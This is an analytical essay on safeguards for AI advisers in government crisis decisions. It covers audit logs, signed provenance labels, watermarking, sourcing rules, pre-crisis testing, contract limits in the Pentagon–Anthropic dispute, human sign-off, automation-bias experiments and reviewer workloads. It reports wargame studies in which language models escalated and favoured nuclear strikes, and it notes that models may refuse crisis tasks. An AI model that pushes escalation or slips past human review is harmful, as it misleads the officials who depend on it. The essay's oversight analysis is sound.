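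American intelligence analysts already work under a narrower rule of this kind. It appears in Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. If analysts cite a telephone conversation, briefing or chat session that their agency doesn't routinely store, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. The rule covers only material that supports a finished product, so analysts can talk through ideas without having to record every conversation.

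A government could treat its AI adviser the same way and keep only the exchanges that contributed to a product. But that would discard officials' exploratory questions, where an inquiry would look for signs that the adviser had pushed them towards escalation. Keeping every exchange but sealing the record, so that no superior can read it during the crisis, seems a better compromise, although it won't reassure officials who mainly fear the inquiry.

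Logs are harder to store when they contain secrets. A full log of the border assessment would include the text of six intelligence reports, giving spies another place to steal them from. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, leave confidentiality out of their prototype but say sensitive logs would need access controls and encryption. Nakrani's program can store a document's hash in place of its text. The hash can prove which version of a report the adviser used, but only if someone still has the report to compare it with.

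Engineers can settle these arrangements before a crisis, so they need not take up time during one. But an officer who follows a link back from the adviser's answer may find a report that requires a clearance the officer lacks. Finding someone who has it could take far longer than any of the computing.

If one of the six reports turns out to be a forgery during the crisis, staff can use the log to find which assessments relied on it, preferably before the ministers meet. Nakrani's program traced a conclusion back through 100,000 linked events in 0.11 seconds, and searching forward from a report to the assessments that used it shouldn't be much slower. Otherwise, logs are mostly useful later, when investigators establish what the adviser told officials and engineers look for the fault. A log that nobody reads until then can prevent a bad decision only by making people more careful because they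 know it exists.

### How to mark AI-written text

People can read a provenance label during the crisis. The simplest is a line of text above a passage, such as "Drafted by AI, model version 4.2, from six reports; no analyst has checked the sources." Links in the passage can take the reader to each report. The adviser's software can add the label and the links using information already in the log.

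A plain label is easy to remove or fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed labels, described in *Content Credentials*. Software collects statements about a file (called assertions), such as who made it and with what tool. It puts them into a claim, signs the claim and binds everything into a manifest. If someone later changes a signed statement, the signature no longer matches. Signing one record took about a tenth of a millisecond in *Authenticated Workflows*, so signing hundreds of passages would take well under a second.

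Text is harder to label this way than a photograph, because staff copy paragraphs from one document to another and leave the original file behind. The C2PA standard includes a method that hides the manifest in the text itself, using a set of 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. The manifest can survive copying and pasting, but according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the standard recommends the method only where no other is feasible. Administrators of a classified network might also strip out invisible characters as a precaution, since they could be used to smuggle data.

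A government can avoid the problem by storing manifests in a separate database, which C2PA allows for formats that can't hold them. The standard also lets software add a trusted timestamp later if the signer was offline, so an isolated network wouldn't have to wait for an outside service before sending a report.

A language model usually chooses each token at random from several plausible ones, and a statistical watermark uses a secret key to tilt those choices slightly. Readers wouldn't notice, but software with the key can detect the pattern. Google's SynthID-Text selects each token through a knockout tournament among candidates, which the key helps to decide.

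Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, found that watermarking raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 15.6 seconds instead of 15.5. Two other watermarks slowed the model by 0.26% and 0.28%. Many commercial systems also save time by having a small model propose tokens for a larger one to check. Developers who watermark these systems must choose whether to risk losing some of that speed or making the watermark harder to detect.

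Watermarks therefore have bigger drawbacks than delay. Dathathri and colleagues found that detection works less well on short text and on text where the model has little choice of words, and that editing or paraphrasing weakens it. All of these problems apply to a two-sentence summary of troop positions that an officer has reworded. A watermark also gives no information about sources. For text from a government's own AI adviser, a label and a log are more useful. A watermark might still identify unlabeled text copied from an outside chatbot, if the chatbot's company had watermarked it.

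### Sourcing rules that analysts already follow

Intelligence analysts are already expected to show readers where a claim came from, even when time is short. Under Directive 206, they identify each source in a numbered endnote, with its originator, date and classification. They also describe anything that affects its credibility, such as possible deception or the source's motives. ODNI strongly encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

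Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate what the intelligence reports contain from what they themselves assume or conclude. They must also use fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They may not state a probability and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence. An analyst might write that an attack is likely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one intercepted call.

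A label on AI advice should make clear whether the model or an analyst chose the words, because a language model can write "high confidence" without anyone having assessed the evidence.

Federal News Network reported that a standard ODNI issued in December 2024 also covers how analysts should cite AI systems. Pangea Research explains in a guide for practitioners that the citation needs enough detail for readers to judge what the AI contributed, because the model version, prompt and settings can all change the result. A log records the same details, so software could fill in much of the citation.

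If a crisis makes full sourcing impractical, ODNI lets analysts send out a product without it, but they must reissue the product with its sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Sourcing therefore need not delay an urgent report, though decision-makers may not see the sources before they act.

An AI adviser reduces the need for this exception because, as it writes, it can attach the identifiers of the reports it retrieved. But a link to a report shows only that the model received it. An analyst who adds an endnote has judged that the source supports the sentence, whereas a model may cite a report that doesn't support its claim. Software can do the clerical part of sourcing, but someone still has to read the report and compare it with the claim.

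### Reading a label and checking a source

At 240 words a minute, a reader needs five seconds for a 20-word label. Ten such labels take 50 seconds, about 8% of a president's ten minutes, while a single summary of the sources at the top takes five seconds. ODNI also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. Good links can save time too, because a sceptical officer can open the report instead of telephoning several offices to find it. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) gives faster decisions about reusing an analysis as one reason for proper sourcing.

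Sometimes reading the label leads to a much longer delay. Suppose the adviser writes that three reports show missiles being fuelled across the border, and the links show that all three repeat one social media post. An officer then spends 20 minutes trying to confirm the post. A critic could count this delay as a drawback of the label, since the ministers would have met sooner without it.

But the evidence would have been just as weak without the label. The ministers would have saved 20 minutes only because they didn't know there was anything to check. With the label, they can still decide at once if waiting is more dangerous than being wrong. The check is worth making if

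*p* × *H* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that it prevents a mistaken decision, *H* is the harm that decision would do and *D* is the harm from the delay. If the mistake would be ten times as harmful as the delay, the check is worthwhile when *p* is 20% but not when it is 5%. The label gives the officer a better idea of *p*.

Vague labels cause some delays. If a label reads only "AI-written", a nervous officer may check ten passages at five minutes each and find that nine were sound. That is 45 minutes of unnecessary work, done because the label didn't identify the weak passage. An adversary could also forge labels that express doubt to cause such delays, although signatures make that harder. "Rests on one unconfirmed post" is a much better label because it gives the officer a reason to check that passage without casting doubt on the others.

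Staff may ignore labels. If every paragraph carries the same warning, people will probably stop reading it, and an officer under pressure to approve something may read the warning and approve it anyway. An ignored label adds almost no delay, but it is useful only to a later inquiry. Staff would have more reason to pay attention if only the exceptions were labelled, such as a claim with a single source or a passage that no analyst has read.

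A written label can also be lost before it reaches the person who decides. In a nuclear warning, an officer may read the assessment to the president over the telephone. The officer would have to read the label aloud too: "This is a computer's assessment, and it rests on one sensor." That takes about four seconds, and the president can still ask whether a second sensor has detected anything.

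## Testing, training and permissions settled before a crisis

A government can finish some safeguards before a crisis begins. It can test an AI adviser on simulated crises, write limits on its use into contracts and orders, train the people who will read its advice, and settle the instructions that the model receives with every request. This work delays the system's introduction, but it delays a crisis decision only if some of it still has to be done while ministers wait.

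### The questions officials ask first

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), Chivvis and Kavanagh, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe a workshop on an invented crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They brought together experts on technology and on the region, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the assistant. They needed to understand the reasons for its recommendations before they could have any confidence in it, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. The group had to decide whether to trust one more source of advice, which took up time that the assistant might otherwise have saved.

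The workshop was a discussion, and Chivvis and Kavanagh give no timings. The problem may also be smaller than the workshop suggests, because anyone who first meets a system in the middle of a crisis has good reason to ask about it. Officers who had used the same system every week for a year would presumably ask fewer questions, but a newly appointed minister might be in the same position as the Carnegie experts.

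Testing and training before a crisis can show officials who built the system, which tasks it does well and where it has failed. Who built it matters because, as Chivvis and Kavanagh warn, an assistant built by the Defense Department might recommend different options from one built elsewhere in government. Officials can learn all this months ahead, but they must wait until the crisis to ask why the system recommends a naval escort over negotiation, or whether the reports behind that recommendation are sound. A provenance label helps them answer those questions but doesn't remove the need to ask them.

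Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials would ask an untested adviser's staff 12 questions at two minutes each, and that eight are general questions that training could answer beforehand. Training would cut the questioning from 24 minutes to eight. In a nuclear warning, eight minutes is still most of the ten the president has, so an adviser that raises that many questions shouldn't be part of the president's call. In a two-day crisis, saving 16 minutes hardly matters. The better reason for training there is that officials would get their answers from test results instead of from whichever staff member answered the phone.

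The time saved also depends on training the right people. Staff officers may practise with the system regularly while the ministers who ask the questions have never seen it. If ministers won't attend training, the next best option is probably to have an aide in the room who knows the test results and can answer questions about the system.

Training can also shorten the questioning by making officials trust an AI system too much. If they see only demonstrations in which it does well, they will ask fewer questions, and the government will lose the protection that questioning provides. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that officials who think too highly of a system will all converge on its view, and one of their experts compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh want users to learn where a tool falls short as well as where it works. An exercise in which the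 system confidently gives wrong advice and trainees have to spot the error would probably teach this better than a briefing.

Some of the delay the workshop identified would remain no matter how well a government prepared its own AI adviser. In another scenario the group considered, a fake video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Policymakers would have to work out whether the video was genuine while the public and Congress pressed for a tougher response.

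### Tests and instructions prepared in advance

Researchers have tested language models on invented international crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a study by Jensen and colleagues that compared seven models on 400 scenarios, using 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. A British or American government choosing an AI adviser would want to know this before a crisis.

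Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with changes that any user could make. They adapted a wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which eight copies of one language model each play a country with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chooses from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then summarises the results, and the next day starts from that summary. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear use.

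Elbaum and Panter used only the neutral starting scenario, without an invasion or a cyberattack. They chose Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to control. First they lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Then they returned the temperature to 1.0 and added one of three short texts to the prompt. One summarised research on escalation. Another was an instruction for the model to write privately, before acting, about balancing its aims against the risk of an unwanted response. The third was an instruction to write about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

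| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private planning about risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private planning about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation before it chose an action reduced escalation the most, while giving it facts about escalation had little effect. In the original version, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. When the model wrote about de-escalation first, there were none. That is encouraging, but ten games are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If nuclear use occurred in an average of one game in ten, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing none in ten games.

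This protection takes very little time in a crisis. Each added text was under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800 words. The private writing had a limit of 250 words, or roughly 330 tokens. Writing that much would take about five seconds at 15.5 milliseconds per token, the speed Dathathri and colleagues measured for a different model. Lowering the temperature should take no extra time.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results don't support such a broad conclusion. They tested one small model, and its average score still rose during the 14 days in every version they plotted. Even with the de-escalation text, it reached 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the text. They also acknowledge that their game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their aims. This is a serious gap, since an adviser that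 always recommended backing down would score very well and might encourage an attack.

They expected many of the more sophisticated models to escalate less often than the one they chose, which may be too hopeful. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, quickly favoured launching warheads in a recent war game at King's College London. A government should therefore test its instructions on the exact model it will use, and check that the adviser can still recommend firmness when that is the better option. It should also decide who may change the instructions, because if any user can delete them, a commander who dislikes the adviser's caution can remove it in a few seconds.

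### Asking permission during an attack

Limits on use can delay a decision if officials have to ask somebody to lift them. This possibility became central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its models with autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Emil Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would still refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its models could stop them.

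People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar account of a January meeting, where the question involved an intercontinental ballistic missile, and summed up Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed its models to support missile defence. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered to exempt missile defence from its ban on autonomous weapons. It is hard to be confident about what Amodei said, because the people who described his answer are unnamed and on one side of a bitter dispute, and Anthropic has an interest in denying their account.

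A sentence in the contract that permits missile defence takes no time during an attack, even if lawyers spent months arguing over it. Asking the company for permission during the attack could take too long. Suppose it took five minutes to reach someone with the authority to agree and five more to settle the terms. Those ten minutes would be a third of a missile's flight from Russia and all the time the president has to decide. Even a one-minute call would be too slow for the interceptor that Michael hopes will work within 90 seconds.

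If the officials are right, the Pentagon lacked a permission it needed, and the remedy was to write one. Anthropic says it had already offered that permission. In either case, the need for speed doesn't justify removing the limits on everything else.

A better argument for the Pentagon's position than the missile example is that nobody can list every use of AI in advance, and a crisis is likely to produce one that the negotiators never imagined. As a senior official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." But a contract can also include a procedure for unforeseen uses. It might let the government go ahead in an emergency and tell the company within a day, much as ODNI lets analysts issue an urgent report and add the sources later. A company might reject such a clause because a government could declare an emergency whenever a limit became inconvenient. The two sides can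 have that disagreement about trust before a crisis.

The same applies to limits a government puts in its own orders. If only one official can waive a rule, and that official is on an aeroplane, the wait could last hours. Naming two deputies in the order would avoid most of that delay.

The two limits Anthropic insisted on, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, had little bearing on advice, because a system that drafts options for ministers does neither. According to Anthropic, the military was already using Claude to analyse intelligence and plan operations. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, calling the limits "reasonable". Shanahan also thought language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", particularly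 for fully autonomous weapons.

### The dispute since February

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Amodei refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had been using Claude since March 2025 under an agreed policy and had asked for the wider terms that September, according to Anthropic's later court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

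Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department.

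Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

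The judges also considered whether a supplier could obstruct the military through the model itself. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. But according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court's majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company had no further access to the model.

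If a model refuses a request during a crisis, staff have to reword it or do the task by hand, and they may not know which will be quicker. A government can look for refusals beforehand by testing the model on the tasks it expects in a crisis. If it then keeps that exact version on its own network, the supplier can't add new restrictions later. The tests won't find every refusal, since a model may respond differently to a slightly different request, but staff can prepare to do by hand any tasks the model refused.

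Changing supplier also takes preparation, because the new model needs its own tests and instructions, and staff have to learn where it fails. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report in March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing campaign in Iran, weeks after Trump's order. A government that replaces its AI model during a war risks facing the Carnegie experts' questions again. Keeping a second model tested and ready would reduce that risk but would require more testing.

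### When new models arrive faster than test results

AI companies release new models so often that testing one might take longer than the gap before the next. A government that waited for test results would then never be using the latest model. Hegseth's January memorandum, which sets a 30-day deadline for deploying new models, reflects this worry.

Testing models before use keeps the government behind the latest release, but by a fixed amount. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days and testing takes 90. If there are enough testers to test more than one model at once, the government will always be using a model that is between 90 and 150 days old. Without testing, it would use one up to 60 days old. The lag stays at 90 days, and cutting the tests to 30 days would reduce it to 30.

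How much the lag matters in a crisis depends on how much better the newer model is at the work. The older model may be somewhat slower or less accurate at summarising reports and drafting options, but staff already know its weaknesses and can start using it at once. The lag matters more if the older model has a security flaw that an adversary can exploit, so a government should be able to withdraw a model quickly.

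Much of the testing can also be fast. Elbaum and Panter queried their model over 1,300 times for each temperature setting. At ten seconds a query, each setting would take less than four hours. At the same rate, 66,000 questions, the scale of Jensen and colleagues' study, would take about nine hours on 20 copies of a model. Reviewing security, having people judge the difficult answers and retraining staff take longer. It would be sensible to repeat the automated tests after every update and save the slower work for models whose answers had changed noticeably.

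In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a compromise between speed and testing. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon set up a rapid deployment framework that aims to put AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of public release. Officials would standardise security reviews, reuse paperwork from earlier approvals and monitor systems after deployment. A registry would track each system's version history and performance.

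The 30 days are an objective, but the Pentagon would have to meet all existing requirements for testing and evaluation. On a plain reading, a test that needs 45 days would be allowed 45 days. In practice, officials may feel pressure to shorten tests, because they would measure how long approval takes and report to Congress every year on their progress towards the 30-day objective. The subcommittee didn't ask for a similar annual report on the test results.

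Another section of the text, which matters more for AI advisers, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends or materially influences operational decisions about the use of force. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover systems that only advise. The updated policies would have to include testing and user training in proportion to the risk, and procedures for fielding a system quickly after its model or data changes.

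None of this is law yet. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed the wider bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate hasn't taken up its own version since an attempt to begin debate failed that month. Staff of the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) considers a vote in either chamber unlikely before December but still expects a law to pass. The bills expire if Congress hasn't finished by 3 January 2027, and a final law might not contain the framework in this form.

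A government also needs a rule for new models released during a crisis. The simplest rule is to keep using the tested version until the crisis ends, unless someone finds a dangerous fault in it. Unforeseen tasks are harder to make rules for, because the government may have to choose between using a model that hasn't been tested for the task and going without AI advice. A named official could run a short trial and then approve the new use for a few days, with a warning to everyone who reads the results.

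An hour's trial would probably reveal a model that refuses the task or gets most of it wrong, but it could miss rarer failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 attempts, 20 trial runs have an 82% chance of missing it.

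## Human sign-off and required pauses

Advance tests miss some rare mistakes, so a government may also want someone to review an AI adviser's output before anyone relies on it. This sign-off happens during the crisis and can take far longer than writing a log entry or reading a label. The delay depends mostly on what the person has to approve.

### The steps in a sign-off

Suppose an AI adviser has drafted two pages of options for the border crisis, and a duty officer has to approve them before they go to ministers. The sign-off takes about 13 minutes, based on times invented for this example.

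| Step | Time | Effect of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the officer | 4 minutes | None, if a qualified deputy is already in the room |
| Read the draft | 2 minutes | The officer approves something unread |
| Check the main claims against the reports | 6 minutes | Errors that sound plausible get through |
| Decide | 1 minute | The officer approves by default |
| Record the approval | A few seconds | An inquiry can't tell who approved the draft |

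Finding the officer takes four minutes, almost a third of the time, and keeping a deputy in the room would remove that delay without weakening the review. Checking the reports takes nearly half the time and provides most of the protection. But it is also the easiest step to skip, because the log records the same approval whether the officer spent six minutes on the reports or none. Logging which reports the officer opened would at least make a hurried approval visible afterwards.

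### Approving an output, a recommendation or an action

Suppose the adviser produces 40 summaries, translations and drafts during the crisis. Staff use them to write one recommendation, and ministers then decide whether to send troops.

If a rule requires sign-off on every output, people have to do 40 reviews. At three minutes each, that is two hours of work, though several people could share it. Some of that work would happen anyway, because an analyst who asks for a summary will read it. But if the system translates intercepted messages and then summarises its own translations, nobody would otherwise read the translations, so approving each one adds work.

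Sign-off on the final recommendation requires only one review. In many headquarters, a senior officer already reads papers before they go to the decision-maker, so the rule mostly formalizes and records an existing step. It adds a step only if AI drafts would otherwise go to the decision-maker without review.

Requiring human sign-off on the action itself usually adds no delay, because ministers have to authorise the troops whether or not AI played any part. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, for example, the HALO Act, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. This requirement would cause delay only for a weapon that could otherwise fire without an order.

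However, approving the action does little to catch the adviser's mistakes. By the time ministers meet, 40 outputs have shaped what they see, and they are unlikely to ask how the system translated a particular message. Of the three, sign-off on the recommendation probably gives the most protection for the delay it adds, as long as the approver can trace its main claims to the reports and has time to read them.

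### How often people accept a wrong answer

In a study of simulated nuclear warnings, 113 people faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. Everyone saw 25 warning indicators. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

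In the group whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% of people launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8% in the group without AI and 9.1% in the group that had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

These results count against a rule that relies on a person making the final decision. Everyone in the study had that authority and could see the evidence against the AI, yet nearly a third of the first group followed the AI anyway. One visible failure during practice seems to have removed the effect, which is more hopeful because staff can practise before a crisis.

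The study had only a few dozen people in each group, and most participants said they had no relevant expertise. None of them received the same assessment from a human analyst, so they might have deferred just as readily to a person. Real officers might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or less careful after a system has been right for two years instead of four rounds.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with a simpler task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

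They changed it 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. If officials are like the public in this respect, a short briefing on AI could make them defer to AI more than no briefing would.

But the switching rate counts people who followed good advice as well as people who followed bad advice, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled them. People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a poorer view of the aircraft, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure.

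Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, examined responses to good and bad AI advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

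The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, against the public's 52%, although the adjusted estimates allow for that. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. And they were students looking at pictures of aircraft, which are much easier to verify than an assessment of a foreign government's intentions.

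An approver can also make things worse by rejecting good advice. In both groups, people failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been confident in their first answer. They also cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

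Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Her best example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. That is a good reason not to require human control everywhere. But engineers can test a catapult launch thousands of times, and nobody can test an AI adviser that way on a blockade of Taiwan, so it is much harder to know when the adviser deserves the same trust.

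Better AI doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 sound summaries in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

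One possible remedy is to make approvers write down their own view before they see the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual experimental design, which follows the same order: people give an answer and a confidence rating, receive advice, and then give a final answer. Participants in the two aircraft experiments also answered first.

The experiments can't show how much judging first helps, because no group saw the AI's answer before making its own judgment. They do show that judging first doesn't always work, because some people still abandoned their own answers for wrong ones.

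*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that more confident people are less likely to switch to an AI's answer. In 206 trials where 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The researchers ran this analysis after the experiment, and it shows only a correlation. A confident officer may also resist good advice.

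Officers take longer to approve advice if they must form their own judgment before seeing the AI's draft. If an officer needs 15 minutes to read six reports and write two sentences about them, the approval takes 15 minutes longer. In the border crisis, the officer could do this while the diplomats wait for the ally's answer, so it might not delay anyone. A nuclear warning leaves too little time for that. At most, it seems realistic for an officer to state a view on the raw sensor data before the AI's assessment appears.

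### The reported checks on Lavender's targets

An anonymous source reported that human approval took 20 seconds for each target from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. At that rate, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, compared with 20 at three minutes each. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) also mentions reports that the system had a high error rate.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian in April 2024, it said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The statement doesn't establish how closely analysts followed those directives under pressure.

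Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

The difference affects which safeguard would help. If operators had only 20 seconds, giving them more time might have saved lives. If commanders had decided to accept a certain rate of error, a careful operator could have spent ten minutes confirming that a target met the standard and still approved it. The remedy would then be a stricter standard, which commanders could set in advance without adding time to each approval.

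### When outputs arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose an AI adviser produces 100 outputs an hour and each takes three minutes to review on average. That is 300 minutes of work an hour, which fully occupies five reviewers. In practice, five are not enough, because outputs arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. When several arrive together, a queue forms, and no reviewer has spare time to clear it.

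A standard queueing model, in which outputs arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average, gives the average wait as

*P* × *s* / (*c* − *a*)

where *P* is the chance that every reviewer is busy when an output arrives, *s* is the average review time, *c* is the number of reviewers and *a* is the number that the work would keep fully occupied. The bottom of the fraction is spare capacity. As it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

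Six reviewers can handle 120 outputs an hour at most:

| Outputs an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 1.8 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 4.7 minutes |
| 116 | 97% | 14 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 29 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Keeps growing |

An 18% rise in the number of outputs makes the average wait about 16 times as long. These are long-run averages, and a short crisis might end before the longest waits develop. But a sudden surge can cause similar delays within an hour. If five reviewers who can together handle 100 outputs an hour receive 160, 60 will remain at the end of the hour, and the next output will wait 36 minutes.

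Human reviewers probably wouldn't let that happen. To keep up with 160 outputs an hour, they would cut each review from three minutes to less than two. There would be no queue in the records, but the reviews would give less protection. A government that measures only approval times might conclude that its staff had coped well.

Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait a great deal at first. At 100 outputs an hour, the average wait falls to 29 seconds with seven reviewers and 10 seconds with eight. But trained people with the right clearances are scarce in a crisis, so reviewing fewer outputs may be easier.

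With sampling, reviewers check a random selection of outputs. Checking one in ten takes 30 minutes of work an hour, which one person can manage easily, and the other 90 outputs go ahead immediately but unchecked. If 5% of outputs contain a serious error, an hour's work contains five on average, and the reviewer will usually see one or none. Sampling is better for discovering that the whole system has started to go wrong than for catching individual errors. At that error rate, a sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one serious error, and three hours of sampling has a 79% chance.

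Sign-off by consequence concentrates reviewers' effort on outputs that could change the decision. Suppose ten of the 100 outputs each hour support an option to use force. Reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each of these, four times as long as before, and the work would take only two hours of reviewer time per hour. With four reviewers, the average wait would be about a minute. The most important outputs would be checked much better, with two fewer reviewers than in the table.

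It is hard to know which outputs those are. A translation looks routine until an assessment relies on it, and one mistranslated verb could make an order to prepare missiles read as an order to fire them. Rules based on document type would miss such a translation. It would be safer to start from the recommendation, use the log to find the outputs behind its main claims, review those, and randomly sample the rest.

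### Pauses and second approvals

A review takes time because someone is doing work. A required pause makes people wait even if the work is finished.

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a pause of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She bases the figure partly on studies of people taking back control of automated cars, in which drivers needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving for up to about seven. On the risk of longer delays, she cites research in which ten-second delays in updating positions made it significantly harder to tell friend from foe.

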